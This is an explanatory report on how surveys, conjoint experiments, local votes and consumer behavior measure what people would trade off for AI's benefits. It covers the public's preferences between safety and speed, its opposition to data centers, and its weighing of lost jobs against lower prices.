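# What the public will sacrifice for the benefits of AI: evidence from surveys, experiments, local votes and behavior

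## How can we tell what people would give up for AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing, programming and reading medical scans. Its developers, and many governments, promise faster economic growth, cheaper goods and services, new medicines, convenience in daily life and a stronger country. The burdens often fall on other people. Some workers lose their jobs to AI or never get hired because of it. AI runs in data centers, buildings full of computers. A large one uses as much power as a town or a city, and its neighbors worry about their electricity bills, water and air. AI systems can also cause harm directly, through mistakes, misuse or their makers' failure to control them.

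People can therefore put up with the costs of AI to get its benefits, or they can give up some of the benefits, such as faster progress or a lead over a rival country, in return for AI safety policy. AI safety policy means rules to keep AI systems from causing harm, such as testing, liability and limits on development. Researchers have run surveys on these trades in many countries, but the evidence from actual votes is mostly American and may not apply to voters in other countries.

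### Why worry is not a price

Americans grew more concerned about AI's effect on the environment in the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), an article on a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and an energy institute at the University of Chicago. But a question about concern doesn't measure what people would give up for AI, because respondents don't have to weigh the harms against the benefits. A worried person may still use a chatbot every day and vote for a new data center, and an unworried person may refuse to pay five dollars a month toward one.

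Much polling on AI doesn't ask what people would give up for it. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, examined the questions in 189 opinion studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that 88% were about what people know or believe about AI, 7% were about behavior and 4% were about emotion. Questions about trade-offs would presumably fall within the 88%, so that figure only hints at how rare they are. The researchers also warn that people who support a use of AI may not intend to use it themselves.

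To measure a sacrifice, a question has to name a benefit, a cost and an amount. Economists worked this out while valuing damage to nature, which has no market price. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, lawyers had to put a value on the coastline, and the US ocean agency, NOAA, asked a panel of economists and survey researchers whether surveys could do it. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) examined contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a public program to respondents, tell them what they would have to sacrifice for it, and record whether they would agree.

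The later *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) is stricter about the details. It recommends that a questionnaire state the current situation, what would change, how much it would cost, who would pay, whether payment is compulsory, how often and for how long people would pay, and how the money would be collected, such as through an income tax or a utility bill. It advises against words like "high" and "low" unless respondents know what they stand for. "Would you accept higher bills for the sake of AI?" follows almost none of this advice. A clumsier question that follows more of it would give a "yes" a definite meaning: "Would you accept a compulsory $15 a month on your household's electricity bill for ten years, if the state let a company build a data center that brought 200 permanent jobs to your county?"

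Any answer to that question is still a stated preference, meaning what people say they would choose when nothing is at stake. A revealed preference is one that people show through actual choices, such as how they vote, what they buy and what they use.

### Forced choices and willingness to pay

The simplest tool is the forced-choice question, which makes people choose between two conflicting goals, such as faster AI development and more safety testing. If pollsters ask about each goal separately, most people will endorse both, and the pollsters will learn little about which one people would give up.

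A question that makes people choose between safety and speed doesn't measure how much delay they would accept. If 60% pick safety, they may have in mind a delay of a month or of twenty years. The question also pushes people into positions they may hardly hold. Arrow and colleagues point out that close to a quarter of the public will choose "don't know" on most attitude questions if the interviewer offers it, but will pick a side if the interviewer doesn't. Wording also affects answers, as fewer people agree to "forbid" something than to "not allow" it.

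Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something or to avoid it. Arrow and colleagues advise against asking people for the figure outright, because people seldom put a dollar value on a public good in everyday life and because they can name a huge number to make a point without having to pay it. They prefer a mock referendum, which asks people whether they would vote for a program if it cost them a given number of dollars. Researchers give different random groups different prices, then estimate how much the public would pay from how the share of "yes" answers falls as the price rises.

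People's answers can be strange even when a survey question includes a price. In one experiment that the panel reviewed, people said they would pay as much, on average, to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Critics concluded that respondents were paying for a "warm glow", the pleasure of backing a good cause, and hardly noticed the number of birds. Defenders replied that the questionnaire had described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so both may have looked small. Either way, a survey that finds people would pay $10 a month to lower the risk of an AI disaster should also check whether they would pay more for a reduction ten times as large.

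A "no" can also be misleading. The panel noted that some people who would be willing to pay the stated amount refuse because they think someone else should pay, such as the oil industry after an oil spill. Similarly, a resident who rejects any increase in the power bill for a data center may think the technology company should cover it. That refusal reflects a view about fairness and is weak evidence of how much the resident values AI. Many valuation studies have also found that people ask for more money to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it. A researcher who asks how much compensation a town would want for a data center will therefore get a larger figure than one who asks how much the town would pay to keep it out.

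### Conjoint experiments

Most real proposals combine benefits and drawbacks. Conjoint experiments imitate this by having people choose between packages of features. Researchers vary the features at random so they can estimate the effect of each one. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in seven countries, with pairs of proposals for regulating AI.

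A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 people each look at two pairs of data center plans and pick one plan from each pair. The plans differ only in the number of permanent local jobs and the change in the household power bill, each with two possible values, which makes four possible packages. The 2,000 pairs contain 4,000 plans, and each package appears 1,000 times.

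| Package (invented) | Permanent local jobs | Monthly power bill | Times shown | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | no change | 1,000 | 700 |
| B | 500 | $20 higher | 1,000 | 450 |
| C | 50 | no change | 1,000 | 550 |
| D | 50 | $20 higher | 1,000 | 300 |

A feature's marginal mean is the average share of times that people choose packages with that feature, whatever the other features. Packages A and B offer 500 jobs, and people chose them 1,150 times out of 2,000, so the marginal mean for 500 jobs is 57.5%. For 50 jobs, it is 850 out of 2,000, or 42.5%. The same calculation gives 62.5% for an unchanged bill and 37.5% for a bill that is $20 higher.

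So the extra 450 jobs add 15 percentage points to a plan's chances, and the $20 takes away 25. If every dollar weighs the same, the 450 jobs make up for 15/25 of $20, or about $12 a month. That is the attraction of the method, since it yields a rate of exchange between goods without anyone having to name one. (The equal weight of each dollar is an assumption. A real study would test several prices.)

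Because respondents had to choose one package from every pair, the four packages average exactly 50%, and they would do so even if all 1,000 people would rather have no data center. To learn whether people want any of the plans, the researcher must add a "neither" option or have people rate each plan separately. Marginal means also don't show how many people share a preference. The 25-point effect could come from nearly everyone leaning a little toward lower bills, or from a committed minority who never accept a higher bill while the rest don't much care.

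Comparisons between groups also need care. Many studies report the effect of a feature relative to a baseline level, here the 25 points for the $20 increase. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) showed that when researchers compare these effects between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, the size and even the sign of the gap can depend on which level they chose as the baseline. Marginal means avoid this problem because they need no baseline.

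### How far hypothetical answers hold up

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay or accept and what they do when the choice is real. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled 131 studies that had measured this gap and found that, on average, people said they would spend about twice what they really spent. According to a university press release on the work, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), warning people about the bias beforehand cut the gap by 41%, stressing that their answers matter cut it by 95%, and asking afterward how certain they were cut it by 99%. Ordinary opinion polls rarely do any of these things.

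The bias distorts some kinds of answers more than others. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed tests from environmental, consumer, health and transport economics and found mixed results. Many studies overstated the total amount people would pay, or how many would accept an offer at all, but were about right on how much of one feature people would trade for another. An experiment on two Montana rivers, which the NOAA panel had described years earlier, found a similar pattern. More people agreed to give money for the rivers' rare fish when the gift was imaginary than when it was real, but those who agreed named sums similar to what real donors gave.

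In a pair of experiments covered by the review, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher for themselves. The researchers' explanation was that people like to look good, to themselves as well as to others, and a hypothetical donation lets them do so without spending anything. AI safety also sounds like a good cause, so people probably exaggerate what they would give up for it more than what they would give up for a cheaper phone plan, though the experiments didn't test this. Opposing something in a poll can also require no sacrifice, since a respondent who says "no" to a data center doesn't forgo any jobs or tax revenue by saying so.

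Conjoint experiments are hard to check against real behavior, because real choices seldom come with a list of the features that people weighed. But until 2003, certain Swiss municipalities decided immigrants' citizenship applications by referendum, and voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, sex, education, origin, language skills and how well they had integrated. Voters then accepted or rejected each applicant by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these results as a benchmark. In 2014 the study recruited 1,979 citizens at random from the same municipalities and had them judge made-up applicants with the same kinds of features. Each person completed ten tasks in one of five formats, which showed one applicant or two, in a paragraph or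 a table, with or without a forced choice.

In the real votes, origin mattered most. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. One survey format showed two applicants side by side in a table and let people accept both or neither. It reproduced this penalty almost exactly, even though one would expect people to hide discrimination by origin from a researcher. Across 21 such effects, its estimates were off by 2 points on average and 9 at most. When people had to choose one of the two applicants, the estimates were off by 4 points on average and 21 at most. The format most like the real leaflet, which described one applicant in a single paragraph, showed no reliable penalty for origin. In that format 72% of people accepted everyone they saw, compared with 56% with the side-by-side table. The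 researchers suspect that comparing two people keeps respondents paying attention.

The experiment failed in two places. The side-by-side table predicted that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37%. When the team repeated the forced-choice version with students and staff of a university in Zurich, the estimates were off by as much as 28 points, and the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared.

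This suggests that a good conjoint experiment on AI can be trusted to show which costs weigh more than others, but not how many people would say "yes" in the end. It also suggests checking who took part. The main Swiss sample was a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, but Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the AI surveys in their database used one. The Swiss success is also limited evidence for AI, because those voters had made this kind of judgment before, using a handful of familiar facts, while few people have ever had to decide how fast a technology should develop.

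### Purchases, use and votes

Evidence from behavior avoids hypothetical bias. Someone who pays for an AI subscription every month values it at no less than its price. But the price leaves out harms to others, such as a translator who loses clients or a household near a power plant. Using AI also doesn't show support for building it. A person who would vote for strict limits can consistently keep using a chatbot, since quitting alone would not affect whether AI gets built, and some people use AI because their employer requires it. Many of the relevant choices, such as whether to accept slower AI development in exchange for more testing, can't be observed in behavior, so surveys are the only way to study them.

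A ballot measure puts a proposal directly to voters. A binding measure changes the law, while an advisory one only records voters' opinion. Measures on data centers may propose a moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects. A binding vote is better evidence than any poll in that voters make a real choice, in secret, and live with the consequences.

A vote on a data center need not be a choice about AI, however. A town that turns one down gives up local jobs and tax revenue, while its residents go on using AI that runs elsewhere. Most of the considerations are local too. Pew Research Center's (2026) survey on data centers covered the environment, home energy costs, quality of life nearby, local jobs and local tax revenue. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans said they would oppose a data center where they live.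 When Gallup asked opponents to explain in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, including 18% who cited water and 18% who cited energy. Sixteen percent named pollution, including noise, and about one in five mentioned traffic, land use and other effects on local life.

Opinions on AI play a part in people's views on data centers. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, close to 80% of supporters and of opponents said that all five listed factors, including AI development, had influenced them. But the researcher Andy Masley reviewed the polling and, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026), concluded that skepticism about AI and distrust of big technology companies do not by themselves explain the backlash, and that bills and noise matter a great deal. A town's vote in favor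 of a data center may not show support for AI either, because supporters in Gallup's polling mostly mentioned the local economy.

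## Do people choose safer AI over faster AI?

The evidence on whether people prefer safer AI to faster AI comes mostly from surveys, because a town's vote on a data center is weak evidence of how its residents want AI itself to develop. The most detailed survey is a conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at two Swedish universities. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults for them, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pollsters have also asked Americans more directly whether they would accept slower AI in return for safety rules.

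### How the experiment worked

Each respondent saw nine pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A short text introduced the benefits and risks of AI in each area. The workplace text, for example, gave productivity and economic growth as benefits and the loss of many jobs as a risk. Every proposal combined one value from each row of this table.

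| Feature of the proposal | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

People chose the proposal they preferred from each pair. They also rated both proposals from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), so that someone who disliked both could say so.

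The purpose of the rules mattered most. People chose proposals for safety about 56% of the time and those for innovation about 44%, a gap of 12.5 points. The gap was nearly the same for the workplace (12.1 points), policing (11.8) and warfare (13.7). People also preferred rules written by governments over rules written by firms, and international rules over national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

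According to the estimates in the paper's supplement, a national proposal for safety written by technology firms wins about 53% of the time, while a national proposal for innovation written by the government wins about 44% of the time. So people who would rather have the government in charge would, on average, accept rules written by firms if the rules aimed at safety. The most popular combination, an international proposal for safety written by government, wins about 59% of the time. The least popular, a national proposal for innovation written by firms, wins about 41%. Lundgren and Tallberg compare the first to the European Union's AI Act and the second to the current American approach.

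### What a 12-point gap means

The 12-point gap understates how often people picked safety when they had to choose between it and innovation, because in many pairs both proposals had the same purpose. Those pairs pull both percentages toward 50%.

Lundgren and Tallberg report that the two proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the tasks, which matches the survey's design. Three features with two values each make eight possible proposals. The survey platform never paired identical proposals, so each could appear with seven others. Three of those seven shared its purpose, giving a share of 3/7.

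Now take 700 tasks, which contain 1,400 proposals, half of them for safety.

| | Tasks | Safety proposals chosen | Innovation proposals chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both proposals have the same purpose | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| One is for safety, the other for innovation | 400 | 244 | 156 |
| All tasks | 700 | 394 | 306 |

When the two proposals differed in purpose, people chose safety in 244 of 400 choices, or about 61%. This figure comes from subtracting the top row from the bottom row. The bottom row comes from the experiment, where people chose safety in 394 of 700 choices (56.3%) and the alternative in 306 (43.7%). The top row follows from the design, because anyone choosing between two safety proposals has to choose safety.

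Dividing the 12.5-point gap by 4/7 gives the same result, a gap of about 22 points, or 61% to 39%. With its statistical margin of error, the pooled estimate is between 60% and 62%. As with any marginal mean, these are shares of choices, not of people.

People chose whichever proposal appeared first 56% of the time, regardless of its content, according to the supplement. The researchers randomized the order, so this doesn't distort the estimates for safety. But since a proposal's place on the screen moved the split from 50% to 56%, a move to 61% for safety is a clear but not overwhelming preference. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, in which they had to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". The preference for safety was only slightly stronger among those who passed.

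### Large differences between countries

The table below applies the same conversion to each country's gap. The last column shows the average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, when Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether they agreed that AI requires regulation.

| Country | Gap in favor of safety (points) | Share choosing safety when the proposals differed in purpose | Agreement that AI requires regulation |
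|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% | 5.5 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% | 5.3 |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% | 5.1 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% | 5.3 |
| India | 3.0 | 53% | 4.8 |
| China | 1.3 | 51% | 5.6 |

When the researchers weight the samples to match each country's population, the gap is not statistically significant in China and falls just short of significance in India. Without weights, both gaps are significant. The Indian sample is the least reliable of the seven. Fewer than half of its members passed the attention check, and 58% had a high level of education, so the researchers had to count some of the few less educated respondents up to 17 times as heavily as the average respondent.

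The pooled figure of 61% weights each country about equally. Weighted by population, it would be much closer to an even split, because India and China have far more people than the other five countries combined. The claim that the public prefers safety to innovation describes Britain, Germany and the United States well, but not India and China.

Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation but had the weakest preference for safety, perhaps because many of them want rules that help the industry grow. Support for regulation, which many polls ask about, is therefore not a reliable measure of willingness to give up progress.

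### Risk, knowledge and social position

Before choosing, participants said whether they saw AI as more of an opportunity or a risk to society. Those who saw it as a risk had a substantially stronger preference for safety than those who saw it as an opportunity. The preference was also stronger among people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference.

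The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the pattern doesn't prove that perceiving more risk would make people demand more safety. They expect preferences to change as people gain experience with AI, and compare this to nuclear power, where accidents have changed views of regulation.

The survey included three factual questions, such as which of four companies is known for developing AI. The 3,274 people who got all three right preferred safety about as much as everyone else, so not understanding AI probably doesn't explain the preference.

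Preferences did differ by social position. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of the three. The gap in favor of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, while their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. Since elites have more influence over policy, this would be a reason to expect policy to lean further toward innovation than the public does.

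The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers hadn't announced it before they collected the data and because it pools all seven countries. People with high incomes made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only about 13% of the German, British and American samples. Indian and Chinese respondents had the weakest preference for safety, so part of the gap between elites and others may reflect differences between countries.

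### Why the experiment has no rate of exchange for progress

This experiment doesn't specify amounts of "safety" or "innovation". Like any forced choice between safety and speed, it shows which people tend to prefer, but not how much progress they would trade for a given amount of safety.

The labels are also ambiguous. A respondent may have taken "AI harms" to mean lost jobs after reading about call centers and warehouses, or loss of privacy after reading about policing. A choice for safety does not necessarily express worry about AI escaping human control, which the three introductions mentioned only in connection with weapons that need little or no human oversight.

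Respondents also did not have to choose a world without innovation. On average, they rated proposals to strengthen innovation about 4.5 out of 7, a little above neutral, and safety proposals about 4.7. These ratings are weaker evidence that people would sacrifice innovation for safety than the word "prioritize" suggests.

### When the costs have names

*AI Governance* is a survey by Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI policy. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), the firm Forbes Tate Partners questioned 2,036 people online between January 29 and February 4, 2026. People first rated the importance of 20 principles for a good future with AI. They then rated principles with a drawback attached, such as verification "even if it slows innovation" and accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Finally,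 they chose between principles that might conflict.

In the first part of Fathom's survey, 90% of respondents rated children's safety "very important". Fathom reports that support barely changed when questions named the trade-offs. On those questions, 86% rated trust and verification as important, and 87% said the same of accountability.

These figures are weaker evidence of sacrifice than they seem. Respondents rated each principle separately, so they could call everything important without giving anything up. Companies would bear the liability, at least at first, and many respondents may have seen that as an advantage. "Slows innovation" also doesn't specify how much, a weakness it shares with the labels in the seven-country experiment.

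In the third part, Fathom asked people to choose between verifying that AI products are safe for children before launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring. Fathom describes the public as split. Nearly everyone wants AI to be safe for children, but many apparently think monitoring is enough without delaying release. Most other polls on this subject offer a faster option with fewer safeguards or none, and large majorities choose caution. There was no such majority when Fathom's faster option included monitoring.

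Fathom found a similar drop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. When no trade-off was named, 83% supported slowing its development until people understand the risks better. Support for international coordination to manage the slowdown was 47%, and it fell to 34% when respondents were told that the United States would have to give up some control. That trade-off concerns national power, so the drop may reveal little about how much people value faster progress itself. The people who use AI most were the most willing to trade safeguards for speed.

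### Polls on slower AI

The most direct question about speed comes from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

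This question is better than most because both options have a drawback and people could say they were unsure. But the choice was between keeping rules and reducing them, and people tend to resist losing what they have, so the answers don't show that 80% would accept a slowdown to get new rules. The question also combined safety with data security, so someone who cared only about the privacy of their medical records had reason to choose the same option as someone worried about catastrophe. Vigers and Lall note that the poll didn't explore which rules people wanted to maintain.

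Other polls have found majorities of similar size with less balanced wording. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said companies should get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23% favored rapid advances. The wording favored the cautious option by describing it as getting AI "right", while the alternative meant rushing and risking mistakes. The two figures add up to 100%, so respondents evidently could not answer that they had no opinion. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, who generally backed rules for safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

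The American result in the seven-country experiment, 65% to 35%, is much closer than Gallup's 80% to 9%. One likely reason is that the experiment presented innovation as a worthwhile aim of regulation, while Gallup's respondents could choose speed only by reducing the rules. The experiment also had no "unsure" option, so people with no opinion had to choose a side, which pushes results toward an even split. The 65% figure is probably the better measure of how Americans weigh the two goals when both sound attractive.

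A deeper problem with these polls is that they treat slower AI as a sacrifice for safety, when many Americans would welcome it. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey of US adults from February 17 to 23, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, 19% said the pace was about right, and 16% weren't sure. The share who said AI was moving too fast was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll covered by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) in May.

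In a late September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI is developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

People who think AI is moving too fast don't see it as a sacrifice if safety rules slow it down, because they would welcome both the rules and the slowdown. If the 63% in Pew's survey who called the pace too fast had all chosen to keep the rules in Gallup's survey, they would account for 63 of the 80 points in favor of the rules. Only 17 points would come from everyone else, including some who weren't sure about the pace. The two surveys were months apart and had different samples, so this only illustrates the overlap. The people making a real sacrifice may be a small part of the majority that chose the rules.

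A better test would name something that people want from AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. Respondents could rate both goals highly, so the difference shows which goal is more popular, not what people would give up. But by their own account, about half of Americans have something to lose from a slowdown, and a poll could ask them about medicines, prices or wages.

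### Rules or a ban

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Each question asked respondents to choose between two of three policies for the most advanced AI. Mandatory standards would require companies to take safety and security measures, including guardrails against the creation of bioweapons and against AI evading human control. With no regulation, users would be responsible for any illegal activity. A ban would stop anyone from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

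| Choice offered | For the more restrictive option | For the less restrictive option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| A ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The ban comes closest of any policy in these polls to a large, definite sacrifice, because people would go without every improvement that needs a more powerful system for as long as the research took. Almost two-thirds chose it over no regulation, but only about one in five chose it when they could have standards instead. AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), an article on a September poll, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. Most people will apparently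 accept a large sacrifice for safety only when they see no easier way to get it.

Some caution is due because respondents came from opt-in online panels and the survey's description of the standards named frightening dangers they would prevent. But the institute's other questions about speed produced similar majorities. Voters preferred a formal review of AI systems, like the one for new drugs, to a light-touch approach by 68% to 20%, and mandatory review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

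Voters aged 18 to 34 were less keen, with only 50% preferring required review. That may change, since young adults have been turning against AI. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

### Putting a price on lower risk

None of these surveys asked people to pay for lower AI risk. The closest thing to a price comes from economic theory. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after a slang term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, models a society that AI could make enormously rich or wipe out. It calculates the share of consumption that a typical person would give up in every period to remove the danger and be certain of the prosperity. If the danger is a 10% risk of immediate extinction, that share is at least 70%, or $28,000 a year for someone who spends $40,000.

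A simplified version of the calculation shows where so large a number comes from. Suppose that a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Giving up a share *s* of consumption then lowers satisfaction by −ln(1 − *s*) each year. Let *p* be the probability of extinction and *L* the satisfaction per year that extinction would destroy. The risk costs the person *pL* a year on average. The most the person would pay is the share at which the two losses are equal:

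*s* = 1 − e^(−*pL*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.7, *L* is about 12, which on this scale is equivalent to consumption falling by a factor of about 160,000. The loss is this large because the lost future is so good, and it would be smaller for anyone who doubted that AI would bring so much wealth.

For a risk of 1%, with the same *L*, the formula gives a share of about 11%, or $4,500 for the person who spends $40,000. Removing a risk ten times as large is thus worth about six times as much. Future surveys could use this ratio to check whether people's answers reflect the size of the risk, since people in the experiment on migratory birds offered about the same sum however many birds they would save.

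The model's answer follows from assumptions about what people care about and doesn't measure what they would agree to pay, which could be very different. Few people who tell a pollster that AI should be safe would give up most of their income to make it safe, perhaps because they think the risk is far below 10%, don't believe the money would remove it, or think AI companies should pay.

A survey could start to close that gap by putting numbers on the features in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. One proposal might cut the yearly chance of a major AI accident from 2% to 1% but delay new AI-designed medicines by two years, while another might leave the risk at 2% and avoid the delay. If the proposals also varied in the size of the risk, the length of the delay and a yearly cost per household, researchers could estimate how much money and how many years of waiting people would accept for a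 given reduction in risk.

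## How many lost jobs would people accept for AI's economic gains?

Most of the polls on safety and speed don't name anything that people would lose if AI developed more slowly. Research on jobs is more concrete, because the gains are familiar ones such as new jobs and lower prices. Political scientists had been studying automation for years before chatbots arrived. Their experiments show how heavily people weigh job losses against other effects, but not how many lost jobs the public would accept in return for growth.

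### New jobs against the risk to one's own

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a conjoint experiment with 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India. Each person saw five pairs of algorithms, the survey's word for AI systems of all sorts, and chose one from each pair to ban. Two of the seven features that varied were economic: the risk that the respondent and people like them would lose their jobs, and whether the algorithm created new jobs. The others included privacy, discrimination and how easily people could understand the algorithm.

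Anyone who banned an algorithm that created jobs gave up those jobs, at least hypothetically. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance of a ban, in percentage points, compared with a baseline such as no risk of unemployment or no new jobs.

| Country | High risk of unemployment | New jobs | Data collected without consent | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
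| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | no clear effect | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9 | no clear effect |
| India | +7 (for a "somewhat high" risk) | −7 | +8 | no clear effect |

New jobs roughly made up for a high risk of unemployment, even though the jobs went to society at large and the unemployment threatened people like the respondent. Adding the two columns gives a net change ranging from +2 points in Germany and Chile to −6 points in China. But neither "high risk" nor "new jobs" had a number attached, so the result doesn't show how many new jobs it takes to make up for a lost one.

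Ehret also predicted how often people would ban algorithms with particular combinations of features. People would ban an algorithm that respected privacy, didn't discriminate and was easy to understand no more often than average, even if it created no jobs and brought a high risk of unemployment. They would ban one with the opposite ethical features at least as often as average, even if it created jobs and put none at risk. Ehret concludes that ethical harms vastly outweigh net economic benefits, but this partly reflects the design, because the combinations changed four ethical features at once and only two economic ones. When each feature was considered separately, the risk of unemployment mattered about as much as discrimination in Germany, Britain and Chile, and more in China and India.

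The samples were small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and came from online panels that people had chosen to join. The Indian sample was 70% male and mostly educated and urban. Ehret ran the experiment in 2019, when few people had used an AI system that could write or program.

### Cheaper cars and fewer workers

Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, quantified both the job losses and the economic gains. In March 2022 they surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturing firm introducing new computer-based technology, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the firm's decision was fair.

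A sixth of the respondents read only about the costs, in a worker's prediction that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the others would have to accept lower pay. They gave an average rating of 3.23. Another sixth read that production costs would fall, that prices might too, and that the firm would gain some jobs and lose others. Their average was 3.68. The rest saw four tables with exact figures for prices, jobs and wages, and their average was 3.37.

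Automation thus looked fairer to people when its benefits were vague than when they were exact. In the average table, prices fell by about 21%, while the firm gained 67 high-skilled jobs, lost 100 low-skilled ones and cut low-skilled pay by a quarter. The researchers suspect that people who saw no figures imagined something better. Poll respondents who are asked about lost jobs in return for "economic growth" may make the same optimistic guess.

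Price affected the ratings more than any other feature in the tables. The average rating was 3.52 when the price fell by half and 3.19 when it didn't change. Job losses, job gains and wage cuts also affected the ratings, but wage increases didn't.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how people weigh jobs against lower prices. The firm began with 400 workers, half of them high-skilled. In the most favorable combination reported, the price halves and the firm ends up with 500 workers, for an average rating of 3.60. In the least favorable, the price stays the same and the firm ends up with 250 workers, for a rating of 3.09. Halving the price accounts for 0.33 of the 0.51-point gap, which leaves 0.18 for the difference of 250 jobs, assuming the two effects add together.

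A 50% price cut had nearly twice the effect of 250 jobs at a firm of 400. If the effect of price is proportional, a cut of about 27% would make up for those jobs, which is about $6,800 off the $25,000 car that was one of the products. Given the margin of error, the effect of the jobs, estimated at 0.18, could be anywhere from under 0.1 to nearly 0.3, but even the higher figure is below the effect of halving the price.

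The researchers offer two explanations. Everyone buys things, while job losses at one firm affect few people, and the media have said so much about lost jobs that news of lower prices may carry more weight. The result is also weaker evidence of sacrifice because respondents were imagining a cheaper car for themselves and a lost job for someone else, so they gave up nothing by calling the deal fair. A person can also think a firm has the right to automate and still vote to tax it for doing so.

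### When the technology is AI

Unlike the factory experiment, a later one with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada presented the new technology as AI. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues compared generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, with offshoring, which moves work to other countries. Across all the scenarios, changes in prices swayed people at least as much as changes in employment. People also favored AI over offshoring, especially Democrats.

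Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) report in *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* that this support fell when the scenario tied AI to job losses, and they suggest that people expect technological change to bring economic benefits. Democrats were generally optimistic even about AI that displaced workers, while Republicans were more skeptical. That division may not have lasted, since Labow reported that by September 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too quickly.

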